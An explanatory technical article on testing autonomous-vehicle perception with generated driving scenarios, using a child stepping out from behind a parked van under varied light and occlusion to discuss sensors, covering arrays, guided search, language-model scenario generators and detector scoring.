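# Testing autonomous-vehicle perception with generated scenarios that vary light and occlusion

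## One event under different light and behind different obstacles

Autonomous vehicles perceive the road through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can measure how light and obstacles affect this perception by generating scenarios, which are precisely specified driving events that they repeat in simulation or on a test track, changing the light and the obstacles between runs.

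Suppose a child steps into the road from behind a parked van while a car approaches. At noon there is plenty of light, but the child moves from the van's shadow into full sun. At dawn the sun is low ahead of the car and behind the child, who appears as a dark shape against a bright sky. On a lit street at night, the van may stand in a dim stretch between lamps. On an unlit road, almost all the light comes from the car's headlamps. In an illustration of a fatal night-time crash in Saxony, from *Area-wide real-world test scenarios of poor visibility*, a human observer can see the pedestrian inside the headlamp beam, but not when the pedestrian is outside the beam and farther away than the lights of an oncoming vehicle.

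The child's path and pace, the van's position and the car's speed are the same in all four cases. The child's entry into the road is the underlying action, the light and the obstacles are the context, and all cases that share an underlying action form a test family. Engineers call the car under test the ego vehicle. The van is an occluder, an object that hides all or part of a road user from the ego vehicle's sensors. The occluder can change between cases, as the light does. An adult's head would show over the bonnet of a low car, but a small child's would not. If the ego vehicle detects the child at noon but not at dawn, neither the child's pace nor the car's speed can explain the difference.

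### What perception does before the car brakes

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual processing steps. The sensors produce raw data, and perception software turns the data into a world model, typically a list of the road users around the car. Planning software uses this model to choose a path and a speed, which the brakes and steering carry out.

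Perception has to detect that something is there, classify it as a pedestrian and not a litter bin, and locate it (say, 14 m ahead and 2 m to the right). It also has to track it by linking successive sightings into one child with a speed and a direction. Each task can fail separately. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about existence, class and state. In the van example, the child may be missing from the list, may be listed as a cyclist, or may be listed with too low a speed, so that the planner predicts the road will be clear when the car arrives.

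A collision does not show which of these happened, or whether any of them did. The list may have been right and the planner too slow to act on it. The planner may have acted at once, but on a wet road where the tyres could not grip. Or the child may have come out so close to the bumper that no car could have stopped. A run without a collision is just as hard to interpret, since a car that happens to be moving slowly enough will not hit the child even if its perception never reports one. Testers therefore need to look at the world model as well as the car's movements. Hoss and colleagues cite a framework from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, according to which perception outputs show at what range the system detects an obstacle and whether it gets the class, place and size right, while the car's trajectory alone does not. The most useful single quantity for the van example is the detection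 delay, the time from when the child first becomes visible until perception reports the child reliably enough to act on. The acceptable delay depends on the pass criterion, the rule for deciding whether the car passed the case.

### How light reaches each sensor

Perception can fail in these cases even when nothing is broken. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a dead pixel, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is still insufficient, such as a camera facing low sun.

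Night affects the camera most because little light reaches it while its shutter is open. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) explains that a slower shutter gathers more light but blurs anything that moves, while raising the sensor's gain brightens the image but also amplifies the noise. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes this as a choice between a clean, blurred image and a sharp, noisy one. A child running at 2.8 m/s moves nearly 6 cm during a 20-millisecond exposure, roughly the thickness of the child's arm.

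Too much light causes a different problem, because it drives pixels to their maximum value and erases detail. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) treat this saturation as a direct threat to detection. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlamps and reflections from snow or ice as common causes of glare. At dawn, an exposure that preserves detail in the sky leaves the child almost black, and one that brings out the child saturates the sky. Combining several shots at different exposures would recover both, but Contreras, Monroy and Bacca consider that too inefficient for real-time use in a vehicle.

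A detector needs contrast between the child and the background as well as enough light, and a dark coat against a dark hedge gives little contrast at any hour. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) sorts pedestrian images by using mean brightness and the share of dark pixels to identify night, and the share of bright pixels together with high contrast to identify glare. Sorting by average brightness alone could easily place the dawn case among ordinary daytime images.

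Lidar supplies its own light. Most automotive units send out a short infrared pulse and time its echo, and the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Possenti and colleagues call lidar independent of ambient illumination, and a good controlled measurement supports this. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) drove a car and an SUV past four roadside lidars in sunshine (28,256 lux) and at night (81 lux), then compared frames in which the vehicle was at the same place to within 15 cm. The median ratio of daytime to night-time laser points was between 0.98 and 1.04 in all eight comparisons.

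Lidar's independence from light is limited, however, because sunlight also enters the receiver. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, models this effect for the common pulsed design. The echo weakens with the square of the distance, and the noise from sunlight grows with the square root of the sunlight's intensity. The lidar can register a target only if the echo is at least five times as strong as the noise. As long as sunlight is the main source of noise, maximum range therefore varies with the inverse fourth root of the sunlight's intensity, so a tenfold drop in sunlight lengthens the range by a factor of about 1.8. This is compatible with the result from Cui's team, who counted points on large vehicles within about 80 m, whereas Guo calculates the farthest distance at which a dull surface still returns a usable echo. The range limit is unlikely to matter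 much for a child who appears 15 m ahead.

Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, so it doesn't depend on visible light. However, its resolution is coarse, which according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) limits its ability to classify objects in detail. At night, a radar may well detect something moving beside the van without identifying it as a child. Darkness and glare therefore remain a problem for a car with all three sensors, because they mainly affect the camera, which provides the most information about what an object is.

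### Behind the van and coming out from it

An obstacle is harder to compensate for, because the van blocks visible light, infrared pulses and the direct path of radar waves alike, and the sensors, all mounted on the same car, view the van from nearly the same side. Cui and colleagues also ran their test with a stationary car between the lidar and the moving one. In partly occluded frames, the median loss of laser points relative to an unobstructed run was 52% for the 16-beam lidar and between 78% and 90% for the three with more beams. The hidden car came back into view at nearly the same position for all four lidars, 8.86 ± 0.55 m along the road. More beams put more points on the visible part of a target but did not make it visible any sooner, because the geometry of the obstacle determines when it comes into view.

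These were vehicles seen from the roadside, and a child is a much smaller target. Even a bicycle at 20 m returned only about as many points as a car at 40 m.

Under full occlusion, no part of the child is in view, and under partial occlusion, only part is. The visible fraction is the share of the child's body or outline that the van does not hide at a given moment. It is zero while the child is completely behind the van. The exposure time is the moment the fraction rises above zero and is unrelated to the camera's shutter. The fraction then rises continuously to one as perhaps a foot and the front of a knee come into view, then half the torso, then the whole child.

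A pedestrian emerging from cover can go from hidden to fully visible in half a second or less. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a set of simulated pedestrians, 160 adults and 40 children, who walk out from cover at 1.27 to 2.80 m/s. Each has a circular footprint 0.6 m across, which takes 0.47 seconds to cross a fixed line of sight at the lowest speed and 0.21 seconds at the highest. Trials with real people at a purpose-built site gave similar figures. In *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that 0.3 to 0.5 seconds passed between a camera first catching any part of a pedestrian coming out between two parked cars and having the whole body in view.

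The time left for braking depends heavily on whether a detector responds early or late in that interval, and there is reason to expect a late response. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones on KITTI, a public collection of street recordings made from a car. This comparison only suggests that occlusion caused the additional misses, because the two groups were different people in different places, and the occluded ones stood farther away on average (16.9 m against 13.2 m). A test family removes these differences by using the same child at the same distance and changing how much of the van is in the way. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates environmental occlusion, where an object hides part of the pedestrian, from crowd occlusion, where other pedestrians do.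 Street recordings mix the two, while a test family keeps them apart, in this case by using a van to create environmental occlusion.

Radar can sometimes detect a fully hidden pedestrian. *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians* (2023) states that combining sensors helps with partly hidden pedestrians but cannot detect fully hidden ones. Kim and colleagues have since detected them with radar waves that bounce off the sides of parked cars. They worked out the shape of the cars and used it to trace the reflections back to the person. In the simplest trial, the radar located the pedestrian 1.4 seconds before any part of the body appeared in the camera image. In trials with two pedestrians, the lead fell to 0.5–1.0 seconds, and stray reflections produced ghost targets. The method reached only 6 to 7 m and needed a gap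 between two parked cars with a suitable surface to reflect from, which a lone van on an empty kerb might well not provide.

### Scenarios, operating conditions and loops

Test drives on public roads would only occasionally encounter a child coming out from behind an obstacle, and would almost never encounter the same event again under different light. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) say that validating higher levels of automation by distance driven is not economically acceptable, and they propose deliberately varying scenarios instead.

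Their terms have become standard. "A child steps out from behind a parked van" is a functional scenario, a description in ordinary words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a permitted range. A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can run. For the van, with made-up ranges except for the child's pace, which uses the walking speeds given above:

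| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario, noon | Concrete scenario, dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of ego vehicle | 20 to 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Child's pace | 1.27 to 2.80 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Distance to child's path when the child sets off | 15 to 40 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| Height of occluder | 1.2 to 2.6 m | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Height of sun above horizon | −20° to 60° | 55° | 4° |
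| Sun's bearing from direction of travel | 0° to 180° | 90° | 0° |
| Street lamps | on or off | off | off |

A tester builds a test family from this table by fixing the first three rows and varying the others. Some combinations make no sense, such as lit street lamps under a high sun, and the definition of a logical scenario in Menzel and colleagues allows for conditions that exclude them. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that the number of concrete scenarios depends on the number of parameters, their ranges and the step size. Ten steps for each of the six numerical parameters and two states for the lamps give two million scenarios, so generators use methods such as covering arrays, which are small sets of cases that include every combination of values for any few parameters.

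A test case is fair to a vehicle only if it falls within the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers designed the automated driving system. For a shuttle designed for daytime use on urban streets, the noon case is inside the domain and the unlit road is outside it, so missing a child on the unlit road would be weak evidence that the shuttle fails its specification. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats the domain itself as a space of scenarios, so the domain's limits can also be written as parameter ranges. For the shuttle, the range for the sun's height would start at 0° instead of −20°.

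A tester can run the van case as an open-loop or a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the perception system receives fixed sensor data, such as a recording of the child coming out, and nothing it reports alters the next frame. Every detector gets the same frames, so differences in detection delay come from the detectors. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on what it perceives. If it brakes as soon as it detects the child's knee, its sensors record the rest of the child from farther back and at a different angle than if it had kept its speed. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) identifies a related ambiguity in the word "concrete", which may refer to fixed parameter values or to fully fixed trajectories. A closed-loop test can fix the parameter values in advance, but the ego vehicle's trajectory is part of the result.

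Closed-loop tests include braking, so they can test whether the car stops within the reaction window, the time between the child's exposure and the moment of contact if the car does nothing. They do not always include perception. In the simulations of *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s, and an emergency controller brakes once a pedestrian is visible to the car. A formula determines visibility from the positions of the car and the pedestrian. Because the simulated car has no detector, a collision may result from the controller or the geometry but not from a detection error.

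## How a generator builds and selects the test cases

### Fixing the action

In the concrete scenarios for the van, the child walks straight across the road at 2.0 m/s, the car drives at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), and the child sets off when the car is 25 m from the child's path. The start depends on the car's distance because, in a closed-loop test, a cautious car may drive more slowly in the dark, and a child who always set off at a fixed time could be across the road before it arrived. A fixed time is enough only in an open-loop test, where the car's path is part of the recording.

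Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, measured how much it helps for a generator to react to the car under test. Their generator controls a second vehicle near an intersection and recalculates its motion as the car under test speeds up or slows down. Across four kinds of encounter, the requested one took place 23% more often with recalculation. The gain came from two of the four kinds, because in the other two the trigger did not depend on what the car did later. The scenes contained no pedestrians, but a generator faces the same problem when the moment a child starts moving depends on the car.

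A distance trigger sets only the start of the encounter, so a car travelling at 30 km/h instead of 40 will meet the child farther across the road.

### Light as angles and lamps

The noon and dawn scenarios already specify the sun's altitude (its angle above the horizon) and its azimuth (its compass bearing) minus the car's heading, so that 0° is straight ahead. With headlamps and two night conditions added, the light might look like this:

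| Light | Sun's altitude | Azimuth minus heading | Street lamps | Headlamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 55° | 90° | off | off |
| Dawn | 4° | 0° | off | dipped |
| Lit night | −20° | no effect | on | dipped |
| Unlit night | −20° | no effect | off | dipped |

Twilight ends when the sun is 18° below the horizon, so at −20° the sun adds no light. The two night conditions differ only in the street lamps, so a tester can attribute a difference between their results to the lamps. Noon and dawn differ in altitude, azimuth and headlamps, so a tester has to change these one at a time to find out which of them matters.

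Low-sun glare occurs only at certain headings. A camera with a 60° field of view covers 30° on either side of the car's heading, so a sun 4° above the horizon appears in its image only if the sun's azimuth is within 30° of that heading. On a real street, the tester cannot choose the heading freely. When the morning sun is 4° above the horizon in London, its azimuth is between about 57° (midsummer) and 137° (midwinter), so the camera never sees it when the car is driving due north or due south. On a street running due east, the dawn values in the table occur in late March and the noon values in early May. A generator can avoid impossible sun positions by calculating the sun's elevation and azimuth from a place, date and time.

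The sun's angle also changes the shadows in the scene. A van 2.4 m high casts a shadow 1.7 m long at noon and 34 m long at dawn. If the sun is ahead of the car, the dawn shadow stretches towards the car. If a low sun shines from the kerb side, the child's shadow can emerge from behind the van before the child does. A detector that responded to the shadow would appear to have a negative detection delay.

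The generator also needs the child's position relative to the nearest street lamp, not just whether the lamps are on. If lamps 8 m high and 30 m apart shone equally in all directions, the road midway between two of them would receive about a fifth of the light that falls directly below one. Real street lamps light the road more evenly, but the child's position still matters. The generator also needs the headlamps' beam pattern and distance from the child, because halving the distance quadruples the light that reaches the child from a given part of the beam.

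### The occluder and the visible fraction

The occluder needs a length, a width, a height and a position. These, together with the paths of the car and the child, determine what fraction of the child is visible at every moment.

Seen from above, the line of sight that just clears the van runs from the camera past the van's front corner on the road side. Let w be the sideways distance from the camera's line of travel to that corner, D the distance from the camera to the child's path, and g the gap between the van's front and the child's path. By similar triangles, the camera can see along the child's path out to a sideways distance of w × D / (D − g), and the van hides everything beyond that.

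Suppose that w is 1.8 m, g is 1 m, the camera is at the front of the car, and the child's leading edge starts 4 m to the side. The visible fraction is zero until 1.03 seconds after the child sets off, when the car is 13.6 m away. If the child measures 0.4 m from front to back, half the child is in view at 1.12 seconds and the whole child at 1.21 seconds. If the car kept its speed and course, it would reach the child at 2.25 seconds, so the reaction window is 1.22 seconds. Moving only the van, so that it is parked 2 m farther from the child's path, makes the exposure time 0.15 seconds earlier.

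If the camera is level with the roof of a parked car 1.45 m high, the top 0.3 m of a 1.75 m adult behind the car is always visible, about a sixth of the adult's height, while a child 1.1 m tall is completely hidden. The visible fraction depends on both the occluder and the pedestrian, so the generator should calculate it for each case rather than offer it as a separate setting.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

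Some combinations of values are physically impossible, such as a northbound car in London facing the sunrise. Others are possible but prevent the interaction the scenario is meant to test. If the van stands too far back, it never hides the child, and if the child appears 0.2 seconds before contact, no car can respond. A third group lies outside the vehicle's operational design domain.

In *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate test cases first and filter them afterwards. For WATonoBus, an autonomous shuttle at the University of Waterloo, they start from a fixed piece of road and branch on discrete choices, such as who is present and which way they go. They then sample continuous values, such as speeds and waiting times, and experts remove the unrealistic cases. This works for a small campus route,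 but the selection of test cases depends on the experts' judgement.

Another option is rejection sampling, in which the generator draws random scenes and discards those that break a rule. It is simple but slow when few scenes qualify. For example, if the generator draws the sun's altitude evenly from −20° to 60° and its azimuth relative to the car's heading evenly from 0° to 180°, only one draw in 48 on average puts the sun between 0° and 10° high and within 30° of the heading.

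A constraint solver avoids the waste by calculating values that satisfy all the rules at once. Rong and colleagues use a language model to translate a description into constraints, such as a vehicle being 10 m from the intersection and 5 m in front of another. A solver then finds positions, speeds and timings, usually in a fraction of a second. They also compared the solver with a learned traffic model by running one encounter over a grid of distances. The learned model failed systematically when the car under test was supposed to be close to the point where the two paths crossed. In the van example, a generator with that weakness would leave out the hardest cases, in which the child appears just ahead of the car.

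### Choosing from 216 cases

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the same pace along the same path in every case, while five factors vary: the light (the four conditions above), the occluder (parked car, van or hedge), the clothing (dark, pale or reflective), the pedestrian (child, adult or wheelchair user) and the road surface (dry or wet). The full grid has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 cases. Running them all is manageable in a simulator, but would take many nights and clear mornings on a test track.

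A pairwise covering array contains every pair of values, such as dawn with a van or a van with dark clothing, at least once. It needs at least 12 cases here, because light and occluder alone form 4 × 3 pairs and one case can contain only one of them. These 12 are enough:

| Case | Light | Occluder | Clothing | Pedestrian | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Parked car | Dark | Child | Dry |
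| 2 | Noon | Van | Pale | Adult | Wet |
| 3 | Noon | Hedge | Reflective | Wheelchair user | Dry |
| 4 | Dawn | Parked car | Pale | Wheelchair user | Wet |
| 5 | Dawn | Van | Reflective | Child | Dry |
| 6 | Dawn | Hedge | Dark | Adult | Wet |
| 7 | Lit night | Parked car | Reflective | Adult | Dry |
| 8 | Lit night | Van | Dark | Wheelchair user | Wet |
| 9 | Lit night | Hedge | Pale | Child | Dry |
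| 10 | Unlit night | Parked car | Reflective | Child | Wet |
| 11 | Unlit night | Van | Dark | Adult | Dry |
| 12 | Unlit night | Hedge | Pale | Wheelchair user | Wet |

The table covers all 89 pairs of values. Each light condition occurs once with every occluder, once with every kind of clothing and once with every pedestrian. The first nine cases contain every pairing of occluder with clothing, occluder with pedestrian, and clothing with pedestrian. Both road surfaces occur with every value of the other four factors.

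The 12 cases can still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian only at dawn, beside a van and in dark clothing, because the figure blends into the van's dark outline against the bright sky. Case 5 has dawn and a van, case 6 has dawn and dark clothing, and cases 8 and 11 have a van and dark clothing. No case has all three, so the detector passes all 12 even though it fails in six of the 216 possible cases. The array contains only 119 of the 261 possible combinations of three values. A three-way array would contain all 261 and would therefore expose this fault. It needs at least 36 cases, one for each combination of light, occluder and clothing, and an array of exactly 36 exists.

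The generator has to apply constraints while it builds the array. A tester who wants the pedestrian fully hidden at the start must exclude an adult behind a parked car, which removes 24 of the 216 cases. Deleting case 7 from the table to meet this constraint would also remove the only case with a parked car on a lit street at night. Sun and colleagues filter their cases after sampling them, but filtering an array afterwards would break its coverage.

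Covering arrays also weaken the comparison that the tester built the family to make. Cases 2 and 5 both have a van, but they differ in light, clothing, pedestrian and road, so if the detector passes one and fails the other, light may not be the cause. To find the cause, the tester can return to the failed case and change one factor at a time. In this example, that takes ten more runs: three for the other light conditions, two each for the other occluders, clothing and pedestrians, and one for the other road surface.

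### Random cases and guided search

Random sampling is the obvious alternative because it needs no construction and works with continuous values. Twelve cases drawn at random from the 216 have a 29% chance of including the combination of dawn, van and dark clothing, and 36 have a 67% chance. Twelve random cases also have about a one-in-three chance of missing any particular pairing of light and occluder. Random sampling is more useful as an addition to a covering array, since it can reach combinations and intermediate values that the array leaves out.

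Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combined it with a covering array in a scenario similar to the van example, where a pedestrian walks into the road in front of a row of parked cars. The tests varied the ego vehicle's speed (10 to 30 m/s) and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed (1.5 to 6 m/s), the model of the nearest parked car (five choices), and the colours of that car and of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers. The light stayed the same. A simulated camera was the only active sensor, and a neural network detected objects in its images.

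The test cases included colour, and combined it with other factors, because the network's errors did not follow any one factor. In one set of images, changing the car and the pedestrian's trousers from blue to white made the network miss the car. Changing the car's model as well, while keeping both white, made it detect the car but miss the pedestrian.

The two speeds, the lane position and the car's model seemed most likely to affect a collision, so the team gave them three-way coverage and gave the colours pairwise coverage. This produced 195 cases. The ego vehicle broke the no-collision requirement in 67 of them, and in 65 the camera system took too long to detect a visible object.

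The search scored each run by how far it was from breaking a requirement. For collisions, the score depended on the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any object. A simulated annealing algorithm started from the cases that had only just passed and changed their parameters at random. It kept changes that lowered the score and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes accepted one that raised it. Up to 300 further runs for each requirement found 5 more collisions and 8 more late detections.

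These figures do not show that the array is a better method than the search, because the array had already found the easy failures and the search started from cases that the vehicle had passed. A fair comparison would have needed 300 random runs from the same budget, which the study does not report. The speeds also contributed to the high collision count. The team set up the encounter so that the ego vehicle was 1.4 seconds from the pedestrian when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 m/s that is 42 m, but stopping at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, so a vehicle that reacted only at that point would hit the pedestrian however good its perception was. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge that they chose speeds to challenge the brakes, and they warn that a search for collisions can produce road users whom no vehicle could avoid.

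Fixing the underlying action prevents the search from speeding up the pedestrian. The search should vary only the context, and the score should be the detection delay rather than the distance to a collision. Continuous parameters such as the sun's altitude suit search well because a small change usually has a small effect. Clothing and occluder type have no natural order, so the score for a van gives little indication of what will happen with a hedge. Search has also found failures in complete driving systems such as Baidu's Apollo, but a list of these failures does not show how common they are, because the algorithm selects for them.

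Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four values accounted for more than 90% of software failures. That is a good reason to start with small combinations, but the figure is for software in general. A neural network responds to every pixel of the image at once, and its faults may depend on more factors.

### Scenarios from written requests

A tester can also describe a scenario in words and use a language model to turn the description into a file that the simulator runs. *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model to a catalogue of roads, weather, times of day, road users and manoeuvres. The model selects the entries that fit the description and checks its selection. It does this along ten lines of reasoning, and a majority vote decides the final selection. Ordinary code then assembles the file from prepared fragments.

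The test used 92 descriptions, taken from US and Chinese road-safety bodies or written by experts. Placing them at various locations in the open-source simulator CARLA produced 368 scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the system chose 92.3% of the elements correctly, and 87.31% of the files ran. The combined measure, which multiplies the two rates, was 80.3%. The system built a scenario in about 55 seconds, while a human expert took more than ten minutes, although nearly all of the experts' files ran. Fifteen students watched 23 of the generated scenarios and rated their fidelity to the text at an average of 0.97 out of 1.

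Checking that a scenario matches its text description is a lenient test of lighting. The system got the time of day right in 95% of cases, but its catalogue lists entries such as daytime, night-time and morning, which don't specify whether the sun is in front of the car. Requesting a wet road also doesn't ensure that the test will have one. The students marked down a scenario about a slippery road because the file left out the friction and the simulator barely showed the water.

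The 2026 systems use stronger models and are given harder requests. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes 123 descriptions from a CARLA test suite, US crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. Its system writes the program one part at a time (road, ego vehicle, other objects, conditions for starting and ending), and each part can draw on the ones before it. With the best combination of prompts and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 76.42% of the programs ran. Human evaluators gave those programs an average score of 76.12% for matching their descriptions, so the overall accuracy was 58.17%. Two earlier systems scored about 11% on the same requests with the same language model. Chat2Scenic scored lower than Text2Scenario, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the requests and the scoring both differ.

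In Gao and colleagues' evaluation, weather and time of day matched the request in 96% of judgements, but objects and their movements matched in only 58%. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern, with 95% for time of day and 74% for whether other road users yield, speed up or slow down. This is convenient for a test family because the tester can program the pedestrian's movement once by hand, check it, and leave only the context to the language model.

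The remaining errors can be hard to notice. If Chat2Scenic identifies the requested weather with low confidence, it substitutes a clear noon. The program still runs, so a vehicle could pass a "dawn" case in full daylight. *AgentDrive* (2026) describes a generator that checks each output against a required format and retries invalid ones, but noon is a valid value and would pass this check. A better safeguard is to read the sun's angles, the lamp settings and the visible fraction back from the simulator after the run and compare them with the request.

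Human review is another safeguard. For *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two assessors compared simulated crash scenes with the original police reports, and more than 80% of their ratings were full matches on the road layouts with the best results. Reviewers can recognise the wrong junction, but they would struggle to tell a sun at 4° from one at 9°, so the simulator's values are a better way to check the sun's angle.

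### Rendering, labels and the pass criterion

Once the generator has chosen its cases, a simulator renders them or a crew stages them on a track. A crew can move the van and change the clothing on a dummy, but it has to wait for the right sunlight. In a simulator, the tester controls the light, but how realistic the images are depends on the renderer's shadows, reflections and camera model. In one rendered image from the study by Tuncali and colleagues, the detector classified part of a shadow as a vehicle.

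Sun and colleagues represent weather and other outside influences without rendering, using the perception errors these cause, such as greater uncertainty about a pedestrian's position. They then test how the rest of the shuttle responds. This shows how much error the planner can tolerate, but testers must already know how much error a low sun causes, which is what a perception test is supposed to measure.

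For perception, the pass criterion is a limit on the detection delay. Tuncali and colleagues state theirs in a formal language: whenever an object is visible to a sensor but undetected, the sensor must detect it within a time t₁ unless the object goes out of sight again within that time. A tester can derive t₁ from the geometry. In the van example, the car is 13.6 m away at the exposure time and needs 7.7 m to stop at 8 m/s², which leaves about half a second to detect the child, decide and apply the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the margin shrinks to 0.1 seconds. A tester comparing perception across the family should still use the same t₁ for both surfaces, because otherwise the verdict could change when the detector's behaviour has not.

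A detector can satisfy this rule by reporting the child in only one frame at a time, as long as the gaps between detections never exceed t₁. A planner can do little with such intermittent detections. Tuncali and colleagues have a stricter requirement that also limits the error in position, and a tester can also require detection to last several frames in a row. Another of their requirements identifies runs in which a collision soon follows a perception error. They note that this suggests a connection but does not prove that the error caused the collision.

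To apply any of these rules, the tester needs to know where the pedestrian really is. Changing the light does not change that position, so if the child is 14 m ahead and 2 m to the right at noon, the same label is correct at dawn and nobody has to annotate the dawn images. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, a known link between the correct outputs for two related inputs. The tester can also use it to set a relative criterion, for example that the detection delay at dawn may be at most 0.1 seconds longer than at noon. A relative criterion is too weak on its own, because a detector that is equally slow in all conditions passes it.

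A label can be reused in a new test case only if the facts it records still hold. If the occluder changes, the child's position stays the same, but the generator has to recalculate the visible fraction and the exposure time. In a closed-loop test, the child's position on the map carries over, but the position relative to the car depends on how the car has driven. If a program turns a daytime photograph into a night scene, it may blur or remove the pedestrian, so the old label may no longer match the image.

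The most difficult case is a pedestrian who is present but not visible in the image. On an unlit road, a child in dark clothing outside the headlamp beam may appear as black as the hedge behind. The label correctly records the child's presence, but no detector could find the child from that image, so counting the miss as a detector error would be unfair. In a simulator, the tester can check for this directly by rendering the frame with and without the pedestrian and comparing the two images where the pedestrian should be. If they differ by less than the camera's noise, the image does not contain the information needed to detect the pedestrian.

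Such a case should stay in the results. It is weak evidence about the detector, but the vehicle still has to avoid the child, so the tester can check the combined output of camera, lidar and radar against the same label. If all three miss the child, the fault lies in the choice of sensors, the headlamps or the vehicle's speed in the dark.

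## Image experiments: detecting the same pedestrian in changed conditions

The simplest use of a test family involves no driving. The tester collects images of the child beside the van, changes the light or the obstacle, runs a detector on every version and compares the output with the labels. This open-loop test on single frames needs no planner, brakes or track, so it can cover far more pedestrians than a driving test.

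### How testers score a detector

A detector returns boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester discards boxes below a chosen confidence and matches the rest to the labelled boxes. Testers usually measure a match by intersection over union (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover), which normally has to exceed 0.5. If the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a box of the same size placed 10 pixels to one side scores 0.6 and counts as a match, but one placed 15 pixels to the side scores 0.45 and does not. A label without a match is a missed pedestrian and a box without a match is a false detection, so the box that is 15 pixels off produces both errors.

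This rule can unfairly penalize a detector when the child is just emerging. *Occlusion for Free* explains that KITTI's labels span the whole person even when part of the body is hidden. If half the child's width is in view and the detector draws a perfect box around that half, the overlap is exactly 0.5, and the tester records a miss. Detectors mostly learn to draw full-length boxes, though. The typical predicted box in *Occlusion for Free* was within 1% of the labelled height, but 15% of the boxes around largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible ones. These figures exclude any box that was too inaccurate to match a label.

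The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change a detector's miss rate. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians when the team kept every box and 61% when the team kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75. The same change raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 1% to 11%. A low threshold reduces misses but admits more false detections, and a car cannot brake for all of them.

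Benchmarks therefore often report the log-average miss rate. The tester adjusts the threshold until the detector makes about one false detection per 100 images and records the share of pedestrians it misses. After repeating this at eight more settings, up to one false detection per image, the tester takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates. This makes detectors comparable, but some of the settings are useless for driving. With a camera that takes ten images a second, one false detection per image means ten a second. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* adds that a "ghost" detection on an empty road can seriously disrupt the car, while a second box on a real pedestrian matters little.

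Averages also hide weak spots. Suppose a detector produces these (invented) results on 1,000 labelled pedestrians:

| Light and visibility | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, fully visible | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Day, partly hidden | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Night, fully visible | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Night, partly hidden | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 53 | 5.3% |

Splitting the results by light alone gives miss rates of 3.4% by day and 16% at night. Splitting them by visibility alone gives 2.4% for fully visible pedestrians and 18% for partly hidden ones. Only the full table shows that the detector misses most of the partly hidden pedestrians at night. That group has only 30 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is wide, at about 42% to 75%. A test family avoids both problems if the generator produces the same number of images for every combination of light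 and visibility.

### Altering a photograph

The easiest way to get a changed image is to edit an existing one. A program can darken a photograph, blur it, add noise, or paste a van over half the pedestrian. DeepTest, a 2018 tool, helped establish this approach. It adjusted the brightness of road images, blurred, rotated and sheared them, and checked how these changes affected a steering network.

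Editing works well for occlusion because the tester knows exactly which pixels the pasted van covers, but it works less well for light. Dividing every pixel value by 20 dims the child, the road and the sky by the same factor, whereas on a real unlit road the headlamps light the tarmac and may leave the child in darkness. A darkened noon photograph also keeps its noon shadows and lacks the noise and motion blur of a night exposure.

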